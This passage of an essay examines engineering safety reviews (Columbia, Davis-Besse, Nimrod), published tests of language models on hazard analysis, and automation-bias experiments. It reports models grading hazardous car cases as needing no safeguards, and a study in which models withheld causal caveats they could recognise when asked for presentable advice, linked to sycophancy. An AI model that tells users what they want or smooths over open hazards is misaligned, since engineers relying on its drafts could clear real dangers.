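But the engineers were also partly wrong. They concluded that their analysis did not show a danger to the flight, and a group of them confirmed this when a manager asked on 27 January, although most still wanted the pictures. Their briefings also focused on the tiles and did not properly address the panels on the wing's leading edge, which are made of a different material. Even a perfect summary would have included their mistaken conclusion along with their doubts.

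### Davis-Besse

Davis-Besse, the Ohio plant whose damaged reactor vessel head helped prompt INPO's 2004 principles, came close to an accident. In 2001, after another plant found cracks in the tubes that pass through its vessel head, the NRC asked similar plants to inspect theirs by 31 December or justify waiting. An inspection required a shutdown, and FirstEnergy, the owner, wanted to wait for its refuelling outage at the end of March. The NRC drafted a shutdown order but then agreed to let the plant wait until mid-February.

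*Nuclear Regulation* (2004), a report by GAO, the audit office of the US Congress, found that the process behind this decision lacked credibility. NRC staff had no guidance for deciding on a shutdown, so they borrowed rules meant for licence changes. They first judged that the plant failed several of the safety factors in those rules, and never clearly recorded what changed. They also estimated the risk without analysing its uncertainty, which GAO's consultants thought was large enough to make the estimate of questionable value. Even with no allowance for that uncertainty, the estimate was above the level that the NRC generally accepted, which favoured a shutdown.

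In March 2002, workers found that leaking boric acid had eaten a pineapple-sized cavity through about six inches of steel in the Davis-Besse reactor vessel head. Only a stainless steel lining, less than a third of an inch thick, held back the reactor's cooling water, and it had begun to bulge. *Lessons-Learned from Davis-Besse Reactor Vessel Head Degradation* notes that workers found the cavity by chance while repairing a cracked tube.

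People disagreed about what had swayed the regulator. The NRC's Inspector General found that staff had considered what an unscheduled shutdown would cost the company. According to the NRC's reply, the Inspector General linked this to the agency's goal of reducing unnecessary regulatory burden. ENR reports that the NRC's chairman, Richard Meserve, sharply criticised the Inspector General's report. In Ideastream's *Regulating the NRC* (2002), a critic says top regulators overrode their engineers' concerns, while an NRC official replies that the staff unanimously saw no safety problem in running the plant until 16 February. The official added that the staff had considered only the cracked tubes and would have closed the plant at once if they had known about the hole.

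That defence is reasonable but incomplete. The delay added only about six weeks to corrosion that had probably gone on for years. The larger failure was that the question left out corrosion of the vessel head. *Davis-Besse Reactor Pressure Vessel Head Degradation* reports that in 1993 the industry concluded, and the NRC agreed, that someone would notice a leak before it did serious damage. But boric acid clogged the plant's air monitors hundreds of times between 1998 and 2002, and filters collected rust. A company official said he had shown an NRC inspector a report with photographs of rust-coloured deposits on the vessel head. The inspectors did not know what these signs could mean, and assumed the company would deal with them. They did not think the signs important, so they did not pass them on to specialists who might have understood them. The NRC had also rated the plant a good performer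 and so inspected it less.

### Nimrod

On 2 September 2006, a Royal Air Force Nimrod surveillance aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan soon after refuelling in mid-air. All 14 people aboard died. Charles Haddon-Cave, the barrister who led the official inquiry, concluded in *The Nimrod Review* (2009) that fuel had probably reached a hot air duct and ignited, a danger that had been part of the design for decades.

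The year before the fire, the Ministry of Defence had completed a safety case for the aircraft, which was meant to find hazards like the one that caused the fire. BAE Systems, the manufacturer, did most of the work. It presented the work as complete and did not tell the ministry that it had left about 40 per cent of the hazards "open" and another 30 per cent "unclassified". QinetiQ, the independent adviser, did not read BAE's reports. The ministry's own team then rated the fire risk from the duct as tolerable.

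Haddon-Cave traced much of this to a shared belief that the Nimrod was "safe anyway", because it had flown for some thirty years. People who believed this had little reason to look hard, and producing the safety case became paperwork. He also blamed years of budget cuts and reorganisation, which had drawn the ministry's attention away from airworthiness. The safety case gave everyone involved a reason to think that someone else had checked, and there was no meeting in which managers overruled an engineer. Haddon-Cave recommended calling such documents "risk cases", so that their authors would set out what could go wrong instead of arguing for a conclusion they already held.

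Similarly, a 1988 review quoted by the Columbia Accident Investigation Board found that NASA's written reasons for keeping critical shuttle parts in service seemed "biased toward proving that the design is 'safe'" and sometimes ignored significant evidence to the contrary.

### Hindsight and selection

These inquiries share a weakness with the plant events behind the nuclear guidance, because investigators started from bad outcomes. Even if engineers had to prove danger in nine out of ten reviews that ended in accidents, we could not infer anything about the cause from this if the same were true of nine out of ten reviews that ended well. Investigators cannot learn the rate for reviews that ended well by studying accidents. Earlier shuttle flights suggest that it is not small, since shuttles had flown safely with damaged O-rings and survived foam strikes after reviews that accepted both.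 The cases therefore show that an expert group can lose its caution in these ways, but not how often it does or how often an accident follows.

Knowing the outcome also changes how people read the evidence. Someone who knows what happened to Columbia will read the last lines of that slide as a warning, but the engineers and managers saw them among many other lines, and the slide covered only one of many topics. The Board acknowledged that it recognised NASA's blind spots "in hindsight". Memory is another difficulty. Mulloy could not recall when he made a notorious remark about having to wait until April to launch, and witnesses who face blame have reasons to remember selectively. The Columbia evidence relies less on memory, because emails and a meeting transcript recorded what people said before anyone knew how the flight would end.

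Hindsight can affect the statistics. The Rogers Commission later found O-ring damage on all four flights with joints at 63°F or below, but on only three of the 20 warmer ones. If temperature made no difference, the chance that the four coldest flights would all be among the seven damaged ones would be about one in 300. This is much stronger evidence than the group had when it argued over a comparison of one cold flight with one warm one. However, someone chose the 63°F dividing line after the accident, so the evidence is weaker than the one-in-300 figure suggests.

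### Where an assistant might strengthen or weaken these routes

The investigators did not consider language models, so any claim about an assistant's effect on such a review is an inference.

An assistant could easily reinforce a reversed burden of proof, because it tends to answer the question it is given. If a Thiokol manager had asked one whether the data proved that cold would make the joint fail, the accurate answer would have been no. Defaulting to "not yet shown safe" would guard against this. The Columbia Board imagined a manager saying "Prove to me that Columbia has not been harmed." Software has no career at risk, so it could make that demand at every meeting, although the managers could still ignore it. An assistant could also have helped the Thiokol engineers meet even an unfair demand to prove danger, since counting damaged and undamaged flights by temperature takes minutes when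 the records are at hand.

The effect on polished documents seems more worrying. The Nimrod safety case at least left hazards visibly open, so a careful reader could have found them. A model asked to complete such a document can write a plausible justification for closing every one. It would also make long safety cases much less work to produce, without making anyone more likely to read them. But an assistant could also check a document for these faults. It could list the unresolved hazards on the first page, or point out that a formula tested on 3 cubic inches of foam is being applied to 1,920. These are narrow tasks, and an engineer can verify the results quickly.

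Whether doubts survive in an assistant's summaries probably depends on what the organisation tells it to keep. Each level of management could ask for a shorter version of the summary from the level below, as people did during Columbia's flight, and the qualifications would be an obvious thing to cut. But an organisation could also require every version to include the same list of open doubts, with the names of those who hold them. Davis-Besse is perhaps the best argument for an assistant. The plant's staff wrote several hundred problem reports a month, more than the inspectors could follow up, and one regional inspector did not know about the NRC's own bulletins on boric acid. An assistant that searched both the reports and the bulletins might have connected the rust and the clogged filters with the known danger. But it might also have left them out if it had been told to report only matters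 of more than minor significance, which was the NRC's rule for inspection reports from 2000.

An assistant would not remove production pressure, which comes from schedules, budgets and customers. The assistant has no launch date to meet, but the people who choose it, write its instructions and decide when to consult it often do. On the night before Challenger's launch, a Thiokol manager read the case for flying from a handwritten notepad. An assistant could have given him a typed, well-organised version within a minute, and the case might have sounded better supported than it was. An assistant could also have helped the engineers, who had only a few hours to prepare their charts and wrote some of them by hand. A clear page on what nobody yet knew about cold O-rings would have been harder to dismiss as inconclusive.

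## Tests of language models on hazard analysis

An assistant's confident wording does harm only where the content is wrong. Whether the error leads towards a false clearance or a needless stop depends on whether it understates or overstates the hazard. Over the past three years, researchers have tested many models on hazard analysis, almost always without a human team. Their results give some idea of how often the models' drafts are wrong and in which direction.

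### Grading risk in cars

The most detailed test is SAFARI, the 2026 benchmark by Wu and colleagues. They collected 3,000 cases from HARA workshops that certified safety engineers held for real car projects. Every case involves the same malfunction, unintended drive force or torque, but the road, weather, speeds and people nearby vary. Two engineers checked each case and agreed on about 90 per cent of the entries, and a senior engineer settled the rest.

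The nine models were MiniMax-M2.7, GLM-5.1, Google's Gemini-3.5-Flash, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.4-mini, the Pro and Flash versions of DeepSeek-V4, and two sizes of Qwen3.5, 122B and 397B. For each of 1,000 test cases, a model received a description of the situation and three solved examples. It first described the hazardous event, the hazard and the people at risk, then rated exposure, severity and controllability. The standard's table converts these three ratings into an Automotive Safety Integrity Level (ASIL), or QM if the case needs no ASIL.

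The models nearly always identified the right people at risk. With the examples alone, all nine scored above 0.95 out of 1 on this. They did much worse at reproducing the engineers' chain of events, where the best score was 0.2. Another language model, Qwen3.6-Max, marked the answers, but its marks closely tracked those of certified engineers on a sample of 180.

Wu and colleagues found that the models often left out details that matter for safety. In one of their examples, the engineers described a car that surges forward on a downhill road and hits a vehicle 33 metres ahead. The model's version had a straight road and no distance, although slope and distance both affect whether the driver can stop in time. The scenario given to the model included the distance but, as the paper prints it, not the slope, so the model seems to have been marked down for omitting a detail that it was not given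 and that an engineer in a workshop could have asked about.

The models were weaker still at grading risk. The main measure here is macro-F1, which starts from two figures for each safety level. Precision is the share of the cases a model put at that level that really belong there. Recall is the share of the cases belonging there that the model found. The two combine into

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

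and macro-F1 is the plain average of F1 over all the levels, so that a rare level counts as much as a common one. A perfect model would score 1. The best result, from GPT-5.5, was 0.261.

Plain accuracy can be very misleading for this task. Suppose 70 of 100 cases are QM and 10 each are ASIL A, B and C. A model that grades every case QM is right 70 per cent of the time, even though it clears every hazard in the set. Its macro-F1 is only 0.21.

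Something like this may have happened in the real test. Wu and colleagues ran every model twice, once with only the three examples and once also with an instruction to write out its reasoning before answering (chain-of-thought prompting). ASIL C was the highest level in the data.

| | Examples alone | Examples and written reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| ASIL A, B or C cases graded QM, all nine models | 14.9% | 41.0% |
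| ASIL C cases graded QM, all nine models | 10.8% | 39.2% |
| Correct levels, GPT-5.5 | 41.5% | 21.4% |
| Correct levels, Qwen3.5-122B | 23.7% | 53.3% |

The errors in the first two rows are false clearances, and those at ASIL C are large. In the standard's table, lowering one rating by one step normally lowers the case by one level, so ASIL C is three steps from QM. A case can drop straight to QM only if one of its ratings is zero, for example because of a judgment that practically any driver could control the situation.

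Written reasoning nevertheless raised accuracy for most of the models, probably because the labels are skewed towards QM, so a model that leans towards QM gets more cases right while clearing more hazards. Qwen3.5-122B with written reasoning had the highest accuracy in the test, and a company choosing a set-up by accuracy alone would have picked it. However, the false clearance rates are pooled across all nine models, so they do not show whether written reasoning made this model clear more hazards. GPT-5.5 became much less accurate with written reasoning, so the pooled rates probably hide differences between models.

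When given only the examples, the models may well have erred more often on the side of caution. They got only about 30 per cent of the levels right on average. If half of the test cases were QM, the models must have given a safety level to at least two in five of the cases that needed none, whereas they gave no safety level to 14.9 per cent of the hazardous cases. This is a rough estimate, because Wu and colleagues do not report how often the models graded QM cases too high. But the one grading error they describe in detail was too cautious. A car slows from 40 kilometres an hour towards a junction while a pedestrian or cyclist crosses 33 metres ahead, about three seconds away at that speed. The engineers thought most drivers could avoid a collision and graded the case B. The model rated it as hard to control, which made it a D. Such an error costs the manufacturer money for stricter design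 and testing but does not put anyone in danger.

It is not clear why written reasoning made the models clear more hazards. Controllability scores fell in all nine models, and Wu and colleagues single out that rating as a bottleneck. A longer argument may give a model more chances to make a reassuring assumption, such as a driver who brakes in time. This would be unfortunate in a safety review, because engineers may also find a reasoned answer more convincing than a bare grade. Written reasoning did improve one kind of answer, the estimate of how quickly the car must react to a fault.

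Wu and colleagues also wrote a simple program that uses no AI. For instance, it assigns the highest severity whenever the other party is a pedestrian or cyclist, and otherwise bases severity on the difference in speed. They tested nine models with two kinds of prompt, and the program had a better macro-F1 than 12 of the 18 combinations on severity, 13 on controllability and 5 on the final ASIL, though it did worse than all of them on exposure. The best model beat the program on every measure, but a company could easily buy a fluent assistant that grades risk less well than this program.

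These results cover a single malfunction, and the models might do better or worse on brakes or steering. The engineers' labels are also less certain than the 90 per cent agreement suggests, because both reviewers were checking grades that a workshop had already assigned. Developers have since released stronger models, but nobody seems to have published results for them on these cases.

### HAZOP and STPA compared with experts

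In *Can large language models automate the HAZOP process without human intervention?*, Lee, Park and colleagues (2026) gave four models the same piping and instrumentation diagram and compared their worksheets with one that experts had prepared. The models were GPT-4o, GPT-4o-mini, and versions of Llama and Gemini, all now well behind the best models. The worksheets closely resembled the experts', with text similarity scores above 86 per cent, but only 19 to 37 per cent of the models' scenarios were valid. Gemini wrote the most scenarios, about 34 per worksheet, of which at most about 13 were valid.

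The two figures can differ so much because a wrong row can look almost exactly like a right one. If a vessel's outlet is blocked, the pressure inside rises. A row with "falls" instead of "rises" differs from the correct row by one word and has the same guide word, layout and tone. An engineer who skims the sheet will see a normal HAZOP. Llama produced a worksheet for about one US cent, so checking accounts for nearly all the cost of using such a draft.

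An invalid scenario mostly wastes the team's time, but the safeguards in these worksheets had a fault that could make a team more likely to clear a hazard. Lee and colleagues found that most of them were procedural, which would include operating instructions and regular inspections. Safety engineers regard such measures as a last resort. *How good are large language models at product risk assessment?*, by Collier, Gruss and Abrahams, gives the usual order as designing the hazard out, then building protective safeguards into the design, and only then relying on warnings, training and personal protective equipment. A tired team may see an inspection listed as a safeguard and write "no action" next to it, even though the plant has no device that would stop the accident.

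Better prompts may improve a model's hazard analysis. In *AI-assisted HAZOP*, Fulford, Wilkinson and colleagues (2025) took a model through the analysis of a portable water production plant in several steps, with worked examples, and had experts on the system review the output for coverage, accuracy and usefulness. They present the result as support for the early stages of hazard identification but advise caution in places. Fraunhofer IKS, a German research institute, built a hazard identification tool for HARA. Engineers direct the model and check its output at fixed points. The institute argues that a single request to list hazards gives inconsistent results that engineers can't easily trace or review. Tests of a model working alone may therefore understate what a well-designed tool can do.

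STPA may be harder for a model, because each step builds on the one before. Kaya, Bovell and Sujan (2025), in *Large language models powered system safety assessment*, had ChatGPT and Gemini carry out an STPA on their own, along with a related analysis of how ordinary variations in work combine into accidents. ChatGPT was more thorough, but both models failed to reason about the system as a whole and did not follow up on their own earlier answers.

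*From Safety Documentation to Safety Knowledge Support* (Gangopadhyay, Adler and colleagues, 2026) found similar faults across the field. It reviewed 90 papers from 2023 to May 2026 on language models in safety engineering. The studies that relied on prompts alone repeatedly reported missed rare hazards, generic or duplicate entries, unstated assumptions and weak proposals for reducing risk. Missed rare hazards matter most for a conservative decision, because a team cannot be cautious about a hazard it never sees. The evidence is limited, however, because 26 of the papers only discuss ideas without fully building anything. Many of the others use small public examples that may have been in the models' training data, which would inflate the results.

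Some findings also favour the models. When Collier and colleagues tested ChatGPT 3.5 in November 2023 on six consumer products, from window blinds to fire extinguishers, product safety professionals found it better at brainstorming failures and remedies than at the rest of the job. They also found its guidance too generic and occasionally outlandish. That model is long out of date, but Gangopadhyay and colleagues report in their review that later models also produce useful candidate hazards quickly. A team that has finished its own list could still benefit from consulting a model, because it can quickly dismiss outlandish suggestions and might find an important hazard that it had missed.

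Comparisons with an expert worksheet tend to hide this benefit, because listing a real hazard that the experts missed lowers a model's similarity score. To measure the benefit, researchers would need engineers who know the plant to judge whether each item that only the model listed is a real hazard.

### Readings below the limit

Nuclear guidance distinguishes between what is allowable and what is prudent, and one small test bears on that distinction. Iqbal (2026), in *Benchmarking Large Language Models on Multi-Sensor Physical Hazard Assessment*, gave sets of air, heat, noise and vibration readings to GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Flash, Llama 3.1 8B and two models from DeepSeek and Kimi. In 20 of the 60 scenarios, several readings were high but none exceeded its own limit. Occupational hygienists handle combinations of chemicals by adding up each concentration C as a fraction of its limit L:

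E = C₁/L₁ + C₂/L₂ + … + Cₙ/Lₙ

One scenario had carbon monoxide at 56 parts per million against a limit of 70, carbon dioxide at 1,640 against 2,000, fine particles at 44 micrograms per cubic metre against 55, and organic vapours at 810 parts per billion against 1,000. Each reading is about 80 per cent of its limit. These fractions add up to 3.2, and a total above 1 is a reason for concern. According to Iqbal, the models typically checked the sensors one at a time, found each within its safe range, and concluded that the room was safe. When a single reading exceeded its limit, even by 1 per cent, they almost always noticed.

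The scores support this finding less firmly than the description suggests. On whether the situation called for precautions, Gemini scored 0.008 out of 1 for the combined readings, but it also scored only 0.017 when one sensor was plainly over the limit. Marking this strict can't show much difference between the two cases. DeepSeek did recommend more than half of the expected actions for the combined readings. The formula is also meant for substances that affect the body in similar ways, which is doubtful for this mixture, and Iqbal recommends that a certified hygienist check the expected answers. The pattern is still plausible, because a model can easily compare a number with a limit. The prompt supplied the limits but no instruction to consider whether four readings near their limits might be worse than one.

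### Higher and lower than human estimates

In a cybersecurity study, *Evaluating the Reliability of Multiple Large Language Models in Risk Assessment*, Pinto, Labaki and Miani (2026) asked 50 security professionals and five models to rate the risk in the same scenarios from 0 to 10. The models were ChatGPT 5, Claude Opus 4.1, Gemini 2.5 Pro, DeepSeek V3.1 and Llama 4 Scout. They consistently gave lower ratings than both senior and junior professionals.

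*Scalable Delphi* (2026) reports the opposite for one of those models. It compared the models' estimates with those of two panels of security experts, who had judged how likely someone would be to develop working malware with the help of language models of varying ability. Claude Opus 4.1 gave systematically higher estimates, which differed from the first panel's by an average of 12.8 percentage points. GPT-5.1's estimates differed by 5.0 points, less than the two panels differed from each other. On one task, the models put the chance at 51 to 61 per cent and the experts put it at 30 to 39 per cent. But the experts had also remarked that this task was technically easier than its ranking suggested, so the models' higher estimates may have been more accurate.

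Claude Opus 4.1 therefore rated the risk lower than experts did in one study and higher in the other. Both studies concerned security, but researchers asked for a score for an organisation's weaknesses in one and the probability of a successful attack in the other. This is too little evidence to call a model cautious or incautious in general. A plant that wants to know whether its assistant tends to be cautious would have to test it on the plant's own kind of question, with the plant's own forms. The true risk was also unknown in both studies, so professionals who rate a risk higher than a model does may be right, or they may be exaggerating the dangers they work with every day.

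### Caution and the wording of the request

An assistant's caution can also change with how someone asks for help. Okumura (2026), in *When Helpfulness Overrides Causal Caution*, tested Gemini 3.1 Pro, GPT 5.5, Claude Opus 4.7 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 on six business scenarios in which two things had changed together but nothing showed that one had caused the other. In one, a company's staff wrote reports 40 per cent faster after it adopted AI, but the company had improved its workflow at the same time. Similarly, an engineer who sees a pump's vibration drop after a change of lubricant can't tell from that alone whether the lubricant caused the drop.

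Okumura gave each model every scenario ten times with each of two prompts. The academic prompt was to examine the data academically and from the perspective of causal relationships. The practical prompt was to give management advice in a form the user could present at a meeting. Okumura counted an answer as cautious if it named a specific alternative explanation, such as the improved workflow. Depending on the model, 91.7 to 100 per cent of the academic answers were cautious, but only 6.7 to 18.3 per cent of the practical ones were. Okumura then asked the models to reconsider their practical advice from the perspective of causal relationships, without hinting at what was wrong, and 73.3 to 100 per cent of the revised answers were cautious.

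The models could evidently spot the weakness in the evidence but mostly didn't mention it. Okumura suggests that this comes from training that rewards helpful answers, and connects it with sycophancy, the tendency of models to go along with what a user seems to want. A simpler explanation may be that the models just answered the question they were asked, since the academic prompt and the follow-up both mentioned causes and the practical prompt did not.

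The details partly support both. Five of the practical prompts asked how to propose or explain the plan, on the assumption that the company would act, and only 1 of their 200 answers was cautious. The sixth asked how the company should judge the matter, and 34 of its 40 answers were cautious, even though it did not ask about causes either. Okumura noticed this difference only afterwards, and it depends on a single scenario. Claude Opus 4.7, one of the models tested, also scored the answers, although Okumura checked 50 of its scores by hand and agreed with 90 per cent.

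If the result carries over to engineering, a plant manager who asks an assistant to help justify running a pump until the next outage will probably get a tidy justification, and will hear less about what nobody has checked than if they had asked how to judge whether the pump can run. The request to justify puts the burden of proof on whoever wants to stop the pump. A team could reduce the problem with little effort by agreeing on the wording of its questions beforehand, or by always then asking for the weaknesses in the first answer.

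Nobody seems to have tested language models for omission bias in hazard analysis. Omission bias is the human tendency to judge harm from an action more harshly than equal harm from doing nothing. It could matter a good deal when a machine is already running, because leaving it alone feels like doing nothing and shutting it down feels like an action. An assistant with this bias would therefore favour keeping the machine running.

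### Tests without a human team

These studies measured what models write, but a review also depends on what engineers do with it. If a model wrongly clears 41 per cent of hazardous cases, engineers who know the car might correct nearly all of those errors, or they might accept most of them because the reasoning reads well. *Benchmarking Large Language Models on Safety Risks in Scientific Labs*, which uses 765 multiple-choice questions and 404 realistic laboratory scenarios, warns that an "illusion of understanding" may lead researchers to trust unsafe answers. Such a benchmark can show that answers are unsafe, but testing whether people trust them requires an experiment with human participants.

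The tests also have no human score to compare with the models' scores. In the car benchmark, the engineers' agreed grades are the answer key, so the engineers would get full marks by definition. A fairer test would have a second team grade the same cases without seeing the first team's answers. If Siddique is right that experienced engineers would each draw a different fault tree, the second team would also lose marks, perhaps many.

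A lower error rate does not guarantee a safer review. Suppose one assistant gets 80 rows of a 200-row worksheet wrong and another gets 10 wrong. If the first assistant's worksheet is so poor that the engineers check everything and catch 95 per cent of the errors, 4 remain. If the second's is good enough that they check less carefully and catch only half, 5 remain.

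## Experiments on automation bias

Since the 1990s, psychologists have studied how closely people check an aid that is usually right. They began with flight simulators because airlines were then putting more and more computers in cockpits. Unlike anyone in a real safety review, the experimenters knew the correct response to every event, so they could count omission and commission errors exactly.

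### Students in a flight simulator

Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick published the best-known of these experiments in 1999. Aviation Today's *Safety in Avionics Blindly Following the Computer* (2000) took the results as a warning about modern cockpit design. Skitka gives the details in *Automation*, her final report to NASA.

Eighty students each flew eight simulated flights of just over eight minutes. They used a joystick to keep a symbol on a moving target, watched a set of gauges, and pressed a button whenever the aircraft passed a marker on a map. The eight flights included 100 events that required a response. Half the students had a computer aid that announced events and told them what to press. The aid failed to announce six events and gave a wrong instruction for six others. The students knew that the aid could fail and that the gauges and map were always right, so they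 could have caught every error by checking them.

| Events | With the aid | Without the aid |
|---|---|---|
| 88 on which the aid was right | 94% correct | 82% correct |
| 6 on which the aid was silent | 59% noticed | 97% noticed |
| 6 on which the aid gave a wrong instruction | 65% followed it | No instruction to follow |

Students with the aid missed an average of 2.44 of the six unannounced events, and those without it missed 0.18. Nearly a quarter of the aided students followed all six wrong instructions, and only one student followed none. (Skitka counted any button press as noticing an unannounced event, even the wrong button, so the second row is an easier test than the first. Both groups had the same easy test, though.)

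These students failed to check the aid even though they thought it was less reliable than it was. They believed it caught about 81 per cent of events, when it caught 94 per cent, and they underestimated the accuracy of its instructions by a similar amount. Students who agreed that the aid let them off-load responsibility tended to make more errors, with a correlation of 0.44 for omission errors and 0.66 for commission errors.

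The aid still improved the total score, from about 84 to 89 events out of 100. That total counts every event equally, which would be a poor way to score a hazard analysis because one missed hazard can matter more than dozens of routine rows.

### Pairs against individuals

A colleague could help by giving a team a second chance to notice that the aid is wrong. Skitka et al. (2000), in *Automation bias and errors*, tested this with 144 students, who flew the simulator as 48 pairs and 48 individuals. In each pair, the pilot used the joystick and pressed all the buttons. The co-pilot helped watch for events and worked through 75 multiplication problems, which stood in for a real co-pilot's other duties. The experimenters told both students that they were responsible for monitoring.

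On average, participants missed 1.85 of the six unannounced events (31 per cent) and followed 3.25 of the six wrong instructions (54 per cent). The pairs did no better than the individuals on either kind of error.

If two people each miss 31 per cent of events and check independently, both will miss the same event only about 10 per cent of the time (0.31 × 0.31). Pairs would then have missed about 0.6 of the six events. This estimate is rough because Skitka gives only the average for pairs and individuals together. A study with 96 crews would probably have detected a benefit of that size, though it could easily have failed to detect a benefit of half an event. The second person's checking evidently added much less than independent checking would have.

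One possible reason is social loafing, the tendency to make less effort when others share the job. Another is that the co-pilots were busy with their sums. Many people in a safety review are similarly busy, such as a secretary typing up the last row or an instrument engineer thinking about the next node. The experiment does not show whether the same is true of a group that discusses every row aloud. A parallel NASA study of professional pilots in pairs also found both kinds of error, but it had no lone pilots for comparison.

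Skitka and her colleagues also varied what they told the participants beforehand, and this did affect commission errors:

| Instruction before the flights | Wrong instructions followed, out of six |
|---|---|
| You can check the aid against the gauges and map | 3.84 (64%) |
| You must check the aid | 3.31 (55%) |
| You must check it, with an explanation of omission and commission errors and how to avoid them | 2.59 (43%) |

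The explanation cut commission errors by a third compared with the usual instruction, a difference of about 0.75 standard deviations, which is large for a short briefing. Half the participants also saw the word "Verify" next to every instruction from the aid, but this made no detectable difference. Nothing the experimenters tried reduced omission errors.

### The attention account

Raja Parasuraman and Dietrich Manzey reviewed this research in *Human Factors* in 2010 and proposed that both errors come from the way people divide their attention. Someone with several tasks cannot watch them all, so it makes sense to look away from one that an aid handles and nearly always gets right. Each hour without a failure strengthens the habit. When the aid fails, the person is not looking, or looks at the right gauge without taking in what it shows. Parasuraman and Manzey found the effect in both experts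 and novices, and in both teams and individuals. They concluded that training and instructions do not prevent it.

On this account, expertise offers limited protection because experienced operators, although they know more about what can go wrong, have also seen the aid be right thousands of times and have other work to do. Telling them to check everything does not give them more time to do it.

The briefing in the crew experiment is a partial exception because it reduced commission errors. The difference may be that a wrong instruction appears on the screen, where it can remind people of the warning, while a missed event gives no such reminder. In a hazard worksheet, reviewers can see and question a row that relies on a non-existent relief valve, but nothing on the page prompts them to notice that a row about corrosion is missing.

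Skitka also tested whether people trust a computer more than gauges. She asked 70 students to imagine flying a twin-engine plane in which the computer reported a fire in one engine while the gauges showed that the other was failing. She told them how reliable each source was, for instance 50 per cent for the computer and 80 per cent for the gauges, and asked which engine they would shut down. They mostly followed the more reliable source and showed no overall preference for the computer.

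This supports the attention account, because the bias disappeared once people were shown both pieces of evidence. But these students had no other task, and they knew exactly how reliable each source was. A review team has no reliability figure for an assistant's account of a particular pipe.

### Consultants, clinicians and language models

*Navigating the Jagged Technological Frontier* describes a 2023 experiment with 758 staff of the Boston Consulting Group, at least one in six of whom had a first degree in engineering. The experiment used GPT-4, then the most capable model available. On 18 tasks that suited the model, consultants who used it completed 12.2 per cent more of the work, finished about a quarter faster and produced better answers than those who did not.

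The researchers gave a separate group of 373 consultants a business problem chosen to be beyond the model's abilities. The consultants had to combine figures with interviews to solve it.

| | No AI | GPT-4 | GPT-4 and a lesson in prompting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct answers | 84% | 71% | 60% |
| Average time | 38 minutes | 31 minutes | 26 minutes |
| Score for coherence | 5.9 | 6.9 | 7.3 |

The two groups with AI averaged about 65 per cent correct, 19 percentage points below the group without it, a relative fall of about 22 per cent. The published abstract describes this as "19% less likely", but MIT Sloan's *What is the jagged AI frontier?* correctly gives the difference in percentage points. If the AI helped nobody who would have answered wrongly alone, it led roughly one in five of those who would have answered correctly alone to a wrong answer.

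The lesson in prompting certainly did not help, though the gap between 71 and 60 per cent could be chance. The coherence scores are more troubling for a safety review. The consultants with AI were wrong more often, and their answers hung together better, so a manager who judged the work by how well it read would have preferred the worse group. (Whether polished wording itself persuades people is a question for other experiments.)

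Current models might well solve that particular problem. The experiment remains useful because it measured what happens when a model is wrong. The car hazard tests by Wu and colleagues show that much newer models are still often wrong.

Studies of other work with AI have found similar results. *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) describes a randomised experiment in which 2,784 people checked labels that an AI had suggested. They corrected fewer of the wrong labels when a correction took extra effort or when they had a favourable view of AI. The report also cites evidence of automation bias in medical diagnosis. In another clinical study it cites, clinicians were about 6 per cent worse at detecting tumours without AI three months after their workplace introduced it. This loss of skill is different from automation bias but could make it more harmful, because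 an engineer who rarely searches for hazards unaided may become less able to recognise that a draft has missed one.

### Experts doing their own job

*Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (Ziadeh and Knoche, 2025) gives the strongest reason to doubt that these results apply to safety engineers. It reviews 37 studies of people who made decisions with AI. Nine found automation bias and four did not. The survey then looks at who took part in the studies.

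Five of the studies that found the bias recruited online workers, who earn more by finishing quickly, and gave them tasks in which they had no stake, such as predicting whether a criminal would reoffend. Two others used people with relevant training, such as medical students, but gave them work unlike their own. Three studies in which experts did a realistic version of their own job found much weaker evidence of bias. All four studies that found no bias also had experts do realistic versions of their own jobs. Ziadeh and Knoche suggest that much of the bias reported in the literature comes from participants who had no reason to check the system's advice.

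The pattern is striking, but the count is imprecise. The categories add up to ten studies that found the bias, not nine, because the review lists at least one study inconsistently. The review also counts studies without comparing effect sizes, and experiments with busy professionals are often too small to detect a moderate bias. The studies differed in their tasks as well as their participants. Most of those that found the bias involved predictions, which are harder to check than statements about the present.

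Safety engineers resemble the experts in that they know the plant, the work is their own, and they may have to answer for the result. But much of hazard analysis is prediction from incomplete information, and Ziadeh and Knoche say people seek the most help from AI with that kind of task. They also say that long searches through text or images can tire people until they look only at what the AI has highlighted. A 200-row worksheet could easily have the same effect.

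Expertise is also narrower than a job title suggests. An instrument engineer may immediately spot a mistake about a level transmitter but know little more than a layperson about corrosion in the pipe next to it. I expect a hazard team to catch most false rows about equipment that someone in the room knows well, and to do much worse on hazards that no one there has experience with.

The experiment with consultants is also a reason not to be too optimistic, because the participants were skilled and worked on a realistic task in their own field, although no client was waiting for the answer.

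Airline pilots are closer to safety engineers, because their mistakes can kill. *Automation Bias* (Mosier, Skitka and colleagues, 1998) reports on pilots of highly computerised aircraft who flew simulated flights with opportunities for both kinds of error. The pilots made such errors even though they knew the setting well. When they described their decisions afterwards, they were also likely to "remember" cues that had not been there but that they would have expected to see. An engineer who sincerely recalls checking a drawing may likewise be mistaken, so a review needs a record, made at the time, of what people checked.

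### Whether automation makes people bolder

An aid can change how much risk people accept as well as how many errors they make. Skitka asked 61 students to imagine supervising a nuclear reactor. In one version, the computer reports that the core is overheating and recommends an emergency shutdown, while the gauges look normal. In the other, the gauges show the problem and the computer reports nothing wrong. Judging from Skitka's averages, the students chose to shut down about 68 per cent of the time, whichever source raised the alarm. Their preference for shutting down was stronger when a mistake could release radioactivity and harm people nearby.

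Skitka interprets this as a bias towards action. But shutting down was also the cautious choice, so the reactor scenario cannot distinguish a bias towards action from caution. A similar scenario about a car with a possible engine fault suggests that caution played a part. Students favoured pulling over in a safe neighbourhood, but not in a dangerous one, where stopping was also risky.

If engineers behave like these students, they would lean towards the conservative choice when they see that an assistant's advice conflicts with the plant's own data. An assistant's all-clear would do more harm when nobody has looked at the data that contradict it. However, the students were not accountable for a blackout, and licensed operators might decide differently.

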